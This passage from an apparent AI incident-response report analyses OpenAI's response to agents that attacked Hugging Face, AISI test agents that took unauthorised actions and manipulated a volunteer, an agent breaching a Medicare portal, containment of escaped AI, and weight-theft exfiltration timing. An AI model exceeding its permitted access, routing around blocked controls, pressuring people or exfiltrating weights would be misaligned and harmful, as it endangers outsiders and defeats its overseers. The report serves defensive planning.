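| Acting on the June alert | Staff let the run continue | Staff pause the run within an hour | Perhaps, if they had also investigated before starting new runs |
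| Resuming tests in July | OpenAI waited about a day after the rebuild | Tests wait until staff have explained the agents' behaviour | Probably |
| Noticing the attack | No alert led OpenAI to it while it was under way | Depends on monitoring | Yes, if staff had then stopped the runs |
| Linking the two companies' evidence | Four days after the disclosure | Perhaps one day, through a direct security contact | No, the attack was over |
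| Stopping runs on 19 July | 5 h 34 min | Under an hour | No |
| Finding every copy of the model | Nine days after the link to the attack | Hours, with a register | No |

The equipment would mostly have saved time after the damage to Hugging Face was done, though it would still have mattered on 19 July, when agents were taking over OpenAI's own systems. Earlier, OpenAI lacked a rule requiring staff to stop a run when agents crossed a security boundary, and another keeping the tests closed until somebody had found out why. Those rules would have taken almost no effort to write, but following them would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, and the company would have had to accept that delay before any outsider had been harmed.

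Outside reports also emphasize decisions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reads the company's own account as evidence of a failed response. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

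OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left ample time to respond, but the company built and tuned the system knowing what it had to find. In June a person received an alert, investigated it competently and let the run continue. The new monitoring will therefore help only if staff also follow the new rule on pausing.

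### The UK institute's faster response

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the runs caused real harm.

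On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models before it knew whether the models had done anything similar elsewhere.

AISI had an easier task than OpenAI. It had 122 runs to stop, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it knew how they were reaching the outside world. The agents had not attacked AISI's own systems, so its staff could trust their controls. No commercial product depended on the result. Still, the staff treated harm to outsiders as sufficient reason to stop everything, without waiting to learn why it had happened.

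The unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July, at least two days before the alert. Under the time test described at the start of this report, AISI's one-hour response made up less than 2 per cent of the total time. Even an instant response would have saved only that hour, while real-time monitoring of the runs could have saved days. AISI had relied on general security monitoring and is now introducing real-time monitoring of runs. It says it did not revisit its decision to allow internet access quickly enough as models improved.

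Isolating the machines did not undo what the agents had done outside. AISI had to work with GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the people they had contacted. Before this cleanup, one agent had published offers of help and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and used them, which further damaged the tests.

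### Gruetzemacher's framework for larger incidents

OpenAI and AISI could each stop their agents by acting on their own machines. Gruetzemacher's framework also covers systems that have spread beyond their operators' machines. Such a system needs data centres, networks and electric power whatever its goals, and at global scale it also needs factories and robots. Responders contain it by cutting off its access to some of these.

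How responders stop an AI system depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. Automatic circuit-breakers suit accidental cases because separating the systems stops the trouble, and a breaker is easy to reset. Power grids already disconnect this way when their frequency is abnormal. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of steps that people authorise, with more severe steps needing approval from more senior people. Responders would reverse none of these steps until they had verified that the threat was gone.

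He sorts the measures into three classes by what they would cost society.

| Class | Limit | For accidental cases | For adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disruption of one data centre at most | Automatic stop switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks | Shutting down networks or cloud regions, an international response |
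| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and industrial production |

Once containment has worked, the temptation to lift it is strong, because keeping networks and power stations off is expensive and nothing bad seems to be happening. But the dormant copies that Gruetzemacher warns of might sit on ordinary people's devices and restart when the restrictions ease. The only certain protection he sees is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, and he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been close to existential. OpenAI's experience supports this point on a small scale, since later agents regained access through what earlier ones had left behind.

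The July attack is harder to fit into the framework. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, which sounds accidental, but when a control blocked them they looked for another route, as an adversary would. A circuit-breaker with an easy reset would have been the wrong tool, and the short interruption of 5 to 7 July was much like one. Gruetzemacher concedes that distinguishing accidental from adversarial cases during detection is very important and that he does not explain how to do it. A cautious duty officer could use an automatic breaker to stop the system, then treat the case as adversarial until somebody shows otherwise.

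The attack also falls between his first two classes, which are incidents within one data centre and incidents that need restrictions on whole networks. He expects a large jump from one to the other. In July, agents acted on the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face and in customers' accounts at two other services. Each organisation could deal with its own part, and nobody had to shut down a network that the public relied on. Incidents of this size need several companies to act together, and may well be more common than the ones the framework was built for.

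### When containment would itself be a catastrophe

Class 2 measures would interrupt medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people. Gruetzemacher's guide for using any class of measure is that the incident should be roughly as harmful as the measure. This guide leaves out the chance that the alarm is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would kill 10 million people and would certainly stop a system that threatened all 8 billion. By the rule used earlier for pausing a company's training, leaders should order the shutdown if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1 in 800. At that threshold, 799 out of 800 shutdowns would each kill 10 million people in response to a false alarm.

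Few governments would accept such a rule, and Gruetzemacher does not propose it. He reserves class 2 for cases with extremely high-confidence verification and approval from the highest political authority. But his framework sets detection and verification aside, and he notes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. He maintains that a response should still work where detection and verification are poor. That is plausible for class 0, because a company loses little if it isolates a test run by mistake, but a class 2 response depends on the detection and verification that his framework leaves out.

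He proposes reducing the harm of a shutdown in advance. Countries could store food, secure medical supplies and build spare power capacity, and leaders would be readier to order a shutdown if they knew their people could survive it. He also suggests that large power plants keep a physical shutdown control that no cyberattack can bypass. The best justification for these preparations is that they would help in storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks. They would also make a mistaken shutdown less deadly, though perhaps more likely.

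### RAND's global technical options

A RAND study by Vermeer (2025) considered how to respond to an uncontrolled AI system that had already spread around the world. According to Gruetzemacher, it examined three options: using other AI systems against the uncontrolled one, shutting down the internet, and setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude.

Vermeer proposed two hypothetical kinds of AI tool. A "hunter/killer" would find and destroy the uncontrolled system. "Digital vermin" would multiply across computers and compete with it for processing power, though Vermeer was unsure that they could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so responders might end up with two systems outside their control. He thinks such tools would be more useful for removing a system that other measures have already contained, because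 they could not quickly cut off the computers and power that an uncontrolled system depends on.

Vermeer found that a complete global shutdown of the internet would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher argues that partial shutdowns could still disrupt the AI system, though copies would probably keep spreading elsewhere. Responders would also lose much of what they need to coordinate, unless they had arranged other means of communication.

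The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground, and could damage power grids and electronics across a very large area. Gruetzemacher mentions it only as a possible way to create class 2 conditions. Unlike switching off a power station, it could not be reversed when the emergency ended, and the countries below might take it for the start of a nuclear war.

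## Responding to the theft of model weights

Responders to a weight theft have minutes, hours or days to interrupt the copying, then spend weeks or months limiting the harm from a copy that they must assume is in use. A theft plan needs mainly network engineers during the copying, and mainly lawyers, diplomats and the operators of likely targets afterwards.

Once thieves have copied a model's weights, they need to do little more to use them. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to protect weights held in a processor's memory, notes that a competitor could run a stolen model at negligible extra cost.

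### The time available to interrupt the copying

The copying time is the size of the weights in bits divided by the connection speed. A one-terabyte model takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second, about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives responders more time, even if it doesn't keep the thief out.

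Compression removes much of that time. Developers normally compress models only as far as they can still run them efficiently. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, pointed out that a thief can compress a model further and repair it after the theft by retraining it briefly. They compressed a small open model to a sixteenth of its size, and after the repair it lost only 1.6 per cent on a standard knowledge test. They think compression of up to 100 times is possible, but that figure is less certain because they did the full compress-and-repair test only on small models, though their measurements suggest that larger ones are easier to compress.

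The table below shows how long a one-terabyte model takes to copy and how late the developer could detect the theft and still stop it. The detection deadline allows staff 15 minutes to decide and 35 to act, as in the standing plan described at the start of this report.

| Outgoing speed | Not compressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 h 13 min; detect within 1 h 23 min | 8 min; too fast for staff | 80 seconds; too fast for staff |
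| 100 megabits per second | 22 h; detect within 21 h | 1 h 23 min; detect within 33 min | 13 min; too fast for staff |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days; detect within 9 days | 14 h; detect within 13 h | 2 h 13 min; detect within 1 h 23 min |

Alarms based on the amount of data leaving also have to allow for compression. The four-level scale described earlier declares an emergency when 2 per cent of the weights' size has gone to an unapproved address. That would catch a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its original size, or about 6 per cent, but would miss one compressed to a hundredth. The scale's highest trigger, half the weights' size, would miss both. A cautious developer would set both triggers well below 1 per cent and accept more false alarms. It can also watch for unapproved jobs that read a whole model. These are an early warning because the thief has to compress the weights before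 sending them, probably on the developer's own machines.

OpenAI says its new monitoring checks its own models' behaviour for data theft, among other things. If the company used both of its 30-minute periods in full and then took 35 minutes to cut the connection, the cut would come after 95 minutes. That would stop an agent sending an uncompressed terabyte at one gigabit per second 38 minutes before it finished. If the agent compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size and sent it at 100 megabits per second, the cut would come 12 minutes too late. Because this monitoring covers OpenAI's models, the company would need another way to detect a human intruder.

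A thief may send data far more slowly than the connection allows, to avoid attention. Brown and colleagues modelled an attacker who controls a customer-facing server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies to fake accounts. If the developer has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any day and the copying takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With an invented 1 per cent daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 180 days succeeds 16 per cent of the time. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size cuts the copying to about 11 days and raises the chance of success to 89 per cent.

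### Setting a limit on outgoing traffic

A limit on outgoing traffic has to cover the whole data centre, because a thief who controls thousands of servers could send a small piece of the model from each. Suppose a developer wants a full day to notice and stop the theft of a one-terabyte model that has been compressed to a sixteenth of its size. Total outgoing traffic must then stay below about 5.8 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

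A daily limit on outgoing data is practical for machines that only store or train models, but a public service needs to send more. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages a day. Ten million such users would receive about 300 gigabytes a day, nearly five times the limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing the replies, which would allow a tighter limit because text is much easier to compress than weights. The most capable model could also answer a weaker model's questions in a few bits, leaving the weaker model to write the full reply.

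*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends another restriction, which is to let a message leave the server only if it answers an incoming request. An intruder would then also need to control a customer account to send anything out, and the developer can check who its customers are and close accounts quickly.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic in 2025, and its security systems can block a suspicious transfer. The company expects the limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to finish copying a model before somebody notices. These measures do not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

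### Criminal and state attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gave the field its usual way of describing thieves. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 methods an attacker could use, including bribery, exploiting software flaws and armed break-ins. They divided attackers into five categories by the resources behind an operation and defined a security level for each. A developer at level 3, for example, should withstand attackers up to the third category.

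| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
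| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do, but agreed much less about what states could do. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack methods feasible only for the top two categories of attacker. The study's scope excluded planning for the harm after a theft, so its security levels describe how hard a model is to steal but give no guidance on responding to a theft.

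Responders have little time to act, and how much they get depends on the attacker's skill. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undetected for years. A developer may interrupt a criminal group or a careless insider while they are copying the weights, but it may well learn of a state's theft from an intelligence agency months after the transfer ended.

### The first hours

1. **Cut outgoing traffic.** Software or the duty officer blocks all connections from the machines that hold the weights. If the same machines answer customers, the product goes offline too. In an ordinary breach, investigators sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to learn what else the intruder controls. With weights, they would be risking a loss they cannot reverse.
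2. **Freeze access.** Staff cancel every login and key that can read the weights, including their own, and reissue them to a few people whose identity they have checked. Guards stop storage drives from leaving the building. The thief may be an employee, so the people who investigate should not all come from the group that had access.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Besides saving the records of network traffic and file access, as in any incident, staff write down who handled them, since a court may later need them.
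4. **Establish what the thief took.** The developer needs to know which model it was, whether the copy had received its safety training, and whether the thief also has the keys to an encrypted file.
5. **Call the government.** The developer should not wait until it has answered every question in the previous step, because an intelligence agency may already know who the intruder is.

The traffic records show the most data that a thief could have sent out of the data centre, whatever method they used. But a one-terabyte model compressed 100 times is only 10 gigabytes, so a small total doesn't rule out theft of the model.

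Responders should check whether the accompanying code was also stolen. A thief who has the weights but not the code that runs them would probably be delayed only briefly, because RAND thinks the model's design might be inferred from the structure of the weights. Stolen research methods are harder to trace. According to a later RAND study, they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, which would leave nothing in the traffic records.

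If responders interrupt the copying partway, the thief may come back for the rest. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. The developer can try to stop the thief from completing the copy by altering the weights, so that pieces taken before and after the change do not work together. Brown and colleagues describe "moving target" defences of this general kind as promising.

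Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency of serious incidents immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. Twenty-four hours is too long for a theft in progress, since it exceeds all but one of the copying times in the table above. Whatever deadline the law sets, developers need a number they can call at night and reach someone.

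These steps work well against a criminal group that responders catch in the act. They are less reliable against a state, because a well-resourced agency may have several ways in and may have recruited a staff member. Responders who close one route should assume there is another until they have searched for it.

### The following weeks

Once the weights have been copied, responders try to make the stolen model less useful and the thief easier to stop. The ratings below are judgements, because no developer has publicly described taking these steps after a theft.

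| Step | Against a criminal group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Warn likely targets | Good | Good, though a state can wait until they relax |
| Harden defences against the model's dangerous capabilities | Good, if done before the group puts the model to use | Partial, because a state has other means of attack |
| Ask computing providers to look for the copy | Fair, because most groups would have to rent or steal processors | Poor, because a state can use its own data centres |
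| Pursue the thief | Fair if police can reach the group, otherwise poor | Poor for recovering the copy, better for deterring the next theft |

Whom a developer should warn depends on what the stolen model can do. OpenAI reports in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If somebody stole Astra, OpenAI would need to warn software companies, banks and power companies within days. If the stolen model could help make a biological weapon, its developer would first warn health authorities and companies that sell made-to-order DNA. The developer has to tell each recipient what to protect without revealing to other criminals what the model can be used for.

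The developer still has the model, so it can harden defences by using the model to search important software for flaws and giving the results to the people who can fix them. A thief with one copy and limited computing power would search for the same flaws more slowly.

The developer also has to protect its own service. Someone who holds the weights can test requests on the stolen copy, in private and without limit, until some get past the safety training. The same requests may work on the public version. The developer should strengthen the separate filters around the public model, and may have to replace the model earlier than planned.

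Cloud providers can look for new customers who hide their identity and rent enough processors to run a very large model. They will find many innocent ones, because thousands of companies run large open-weight models on the same kind of hardware. Forensic watermarks would help. These are small, deliberate changes that a developer makes to the weights before any theft and can later recognise in a suspect copy. Brown and colleagues found this defence both cheap and effective. If each partner receives a differently marked version, the watermark can also show whose copy leaked. But investigators must first obtain the copy, and watermarks can't help them find one that someone keeps on a private machine.

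Police can arrest members of a criminal group and seize their servers if the members live in a country that cooperates, but this takes years. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. If a state steals a model, a government can expel that state's diplomats or impose sanctions, but it has to be confident about who did it, and the state will still have its copy.

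Criminals may demand a ransom. The plan should decide in advance how the company will respond, since a thief who promises to delete the weights cannot prove that no copy remains. A state is more likely to keep the model secret, which limits how many people can misuse it. If any thief publishes the weights, searching for the stolen copy is no longer worthwhile, and warnings and better defences are the only steps in the table that still help.

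### What developers have published about theft

Developers' public documents are mostly about preventing theft. METR (2025) identified model weight security as a common element of developers' safety policies and described it as measures to prevent unauthorised access.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, include more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, a group that roughly corresponds to RAND's third category. Anthropic's announcement covers blocking a suspicious transfer, but doesn't describe what the company would do after a transfer succeeded. Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind these protections.

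OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring and a requirement that several people approve access. It has a cybersecurity response plan, but its published description of its incident response includes no separate steps for stolen weights. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

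OpenAI was partly improvising. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on severe risks, required security controls for models with "High" capabilities but did not yet specify how to respond to "Critical" ones, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Astra then became OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

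Some developers have promised to tell governments about dangerous models before anything goes wrong. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk that the company has not mitigated. These promises depend on what a model can do and don't cover theft, but they could save time if a model is stolen, because officials might already know it is dangerous.

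The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, stressed that companies do not publish their security level, but estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. If that is still right, a determined state could probably steal their model weights.

Level 5 is some years away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements that developers could meet by 2028 or 2029. Developers would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, behind hardware that physically limits how much data can leave even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. Training one model across several distant data centres might become impossible. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to switch to level 5 within six months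 of deciding to, but the buildings and hardware take years to prepare. Until then, developers are training models that they can't fully protect from states, which is the strongest reason to have a plan for the weeks after a theft.

### Leaks so far

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta continued to give researchers access and asked websites to remove copies, but the copies kept spreading. In July, it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

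In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an older model. He suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral, and did not demand its removal.

Both leaks came from people outside the company who had legitimate access, so a developer's register of copies has to include those held by partners and customers. The leaks show little about how a company would handle the theft of a dangerous model, because neither Meta nor Mistral needed to warn anyone and both could treat the leak mainly as a commercial matter. There appears to be no well-documented public case of an intruder stealing a frontier model's weights. The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because national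 security experts told RAND that the great majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers, a practice called distillation. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "IP theft" and said the administration was looking into whether Chinese companies had done it, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*. Distillation requires continued access to the service, so the developer can still interrupt it by closing the accounts involved. It therefore belongs in the plan for misuse, not the plan for theft.

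### Whether a plan for afterwards is worth having

Prevention probably deserves most of the money, since a company may have no way to get stolen weights back. But response deserves some too, because the harm from a stolen model builds up over time, and responders can reduce it even if they never find the copy.

The passage of time partly helps defenders, because a stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until others can get one as good. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said that its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This is a company's claim about one kind of task, but if it is roughly right, much of what a thief gained from stealing one of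 those models could become freely available within months. Defenders will meanwhile have newer models than the thief.

A response plan that warns defenders early lets them use the time between the theft and the first attacks. Suppose power companies need 30 days to fix the flaws a stolen model could exploit. If the developer warns them on the second day after the theft, they are exposed for 32 days. If they learn of the theft only when the first attacks appear, on day 60, they are exposed for 90 days. The plan shortens their exposure by almost two-thirds, even though it does not recover the weights.

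This reply is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the update to every customer, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. A model that could help someone make a pathogen will also be just as dangerous in five years, even if newer models have surpassed it. Ageing also does little to reduce the danger if a state uses the stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for developers close to automating that research, because a rival could use such a model to build better ones.

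Most of the useful work in responding to a theft of those models has to start before they are finished. Developers already test for dangerous capabilities before release. While the results are fresh, they could write the warnings, list the people who should receive them and ask health authorities what they would need. If a theft happened a year later, the duty officer would have messages ready to send on the first day.

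## Coordinating companies, agencies and governments

A prepared warning is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. A developer that discovers an escaped agent or a stolen model has to work with its cloud provider, the organisations under attack, the police, a cybersecurity agency and perhaps several governments. The developer cannot give orders to any of them, so all the parties have to agree beforehand on who gets the first call, who leads, what each may share and with what legal protection, who speaks to the public, and who can order a company or data centre to stop.

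### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct a June 2026 incident involving an internal OpenAI agent. While researching medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without a password, it sent instructions through the public reporting page and got the server to carry them out. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records.

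The table uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the Guardian's reporting on when the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard of the breach and when officials first contacted OpenAI. The table takes both dates from that article.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
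| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
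| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and the notification to 10 September, which are 84 days apart. But it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent broke in, so the delay was 83 days.

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days nobody had noticed it, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. The other 38 days passed after OpenAI had recorded the breach, 29 at the company and nine inside the government. A standing agreement could have removed most of those 38 days.

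OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In a first notice, a developer needs only to identify the affected system, report whether the activity has stopped and give a contact, and it can send the details later.

The notice also has to go to the right place. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency took 12 days to contact the company. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, but said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

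Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so this delay probably did little harm. If the agent had left itself a way back in, it or anyone else who found the opening would have had almost twelve weeks to use it. Australia has since set up a taskforce to review how it handles cyber incidents involving AI. Its investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

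### The first call and the lead agency

A developer should first call whoever can stop the harm fastest. Suppose a Californian company's agent is using a rented server in Ireland to attack a hospital in Spain. One employee calls the cloud provider that runs the server, while another calls the hospital's security team. A third calls the American cybersecurity agency, which contacts its Irish and Spanish counterparts. The developer needs these phone numbers in advance, and the people who answer need a way to check that the caller is genuine.

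Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the US government staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at an AI developer don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Staff on a general tip-off line might mistake an escaped agent for a routine software flaw and delay investigating it.

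The United States already has rules on who leads the response to a major cyber incident. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the Department of Justice, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation of the attacker. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads assistance to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

An AI incident doesn't fit this division well, because the developer may be both the source of an attack and one of its victims, as OpenAI was in July 2026. CISA would want the company's engineers to speak freely, while the FBI might want to question them as witnesses to a crime. A developer should decide beforehand who will deal with each agency, and have lawyers on call so that legal caution doesn't delay a technical warning.

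Wasil and colleagues also wanted a dedicated emergency unit and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies, because an AI incident could spread across departments. Dividing responsibility more clearly would cost little and is probably more urgent, since a new unit could add to the confusion if nobody had settled whether it outranked the FBI.

### What companies may share and who speaks

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after rehearsing AI incidents with companies in 2024. The playbook lists what a company should voluntarily report about an AI-related incident or vulnerability, and describes what CISA may do with that information, such as analysing it and warning other companies. It is a plan for sharing information, and doesn't put anyone in command of a response or let CISA make a company stop anything.

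The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack if they follow its procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal details. The act also exempts these reports from freedom of information requests and lets companies share them without waiving legal privilege.

These protections have two weaknesses in AI emergencies. The act covers cyber threats and defences against them, so it would probably cover the internet addresses an agent used, but perhaps not the training records that might explain why it attacked. Congress also let the act lapse in October 2025, and in November revived it only until the end of January 2026. A developer's lawyers should regularly check whether the act is in force, and the developer's contracts with partners should include similar promises in case it lapses again.

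Some incidents involve several developers because they share a supplier. After incidents in tests run by Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking abilities for more than one developer, the affected companies disclosed them one by one. When disclosure is staggered, the later companies, and any outside victims they have not yet told, learn of a shared problem from someone else's announcement. A contractor may be the only party that knows which clients share the problem, but confidentiality clauses can stop it from telling them. Its contracts should allow it to warn every affected client at the same time, without naming the others, and should set a deadline for them all to disclose.

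Victims also need to know when a developer will speak publicly. In the Medicare case, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An agreement could let the developer describe what its system did, while the public authority tells people whether they are in danger and what to do. It should also set a time limit, perhaps 24 hours, after which either side may speak alone. Without this limit, a government embarrassed by its own weak security could withhold a warning from other victims.

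### What the United States and the United Kingdom have ready

Separating plans, channels and intentions helps in judging what governments have ready. A plan assigns tasks, a channel lets people reach each other, and an intention is a promise or proposal that nobody can use in an emergency yet.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly states intentions on this subject. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to include AI in incident response standards and in the "fly-away kits" of equipment that response teams carry. It also recommends that CISA revise the procedures that federal agencies follow in cyber incidents, and that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. The kits come closest to the pre-positioned equipment that nuclear plants have, but the plan only recommends adding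 AI to them.

The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, which gives it a channel to them. In an emergency, its staff may already know the model involved. But CAISI was set up for testing and standards and has no power to order a shutdown.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment gives developers a senior official as a contact, but they still need to know whether Clayton, the FBI or CISA would lead in an emergency, and whom to call outside office hours.

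Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which leads the country's defence against cyber threats, has plenty of practice at ranking incidents. It classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant, according to POST, parliament's science and technology office. If an AI agent broke into a British company, the centre would have a working channel and a severity scale to use.

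There is less preparation for loss of control. In a February 2026 parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) said that the science department's register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios. But the National Risk Register, which informs emergency planning, lists AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges, even though an escaped agent that had to be stopped immediately would require an emergency plan.

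A member of parliament asked which mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control over AI. In March, the minister for AI replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), describing research at the UK AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on controlling AI systems. He named no mechanism for coordinating departments. The government may have an unpublished one, but companies and hospitals can't rehearse with it if they don't know it exists.

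The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that the centre proposed powers to obtain information, direct companies and restrict access to models. In February 2026, the centre published another study on how the government can manage the risk of losing control of AI.

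The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 qualifies the centre's conclusion, because it lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. Ministers could perhaps use the act to disconnect a data centre, but they would be drafting the order during the emergency. The government has called for views on a review of the act (UK Government, 2026), so it has an opportunity to prepare such an order in advance.

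### Arrangements between states

On 25 September 2026, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Until both governments say who will answer and how quickly, the channel remains unproven.

Such a channel could be valuable in a loss of control. If an escaped American system attacked Chinese power stations, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. In an early call, US officials could explain what was happening and ask for help disconnecting the machines involved. The channel would help much less after a theft of model weights, because the government at the other end might have stolen them.

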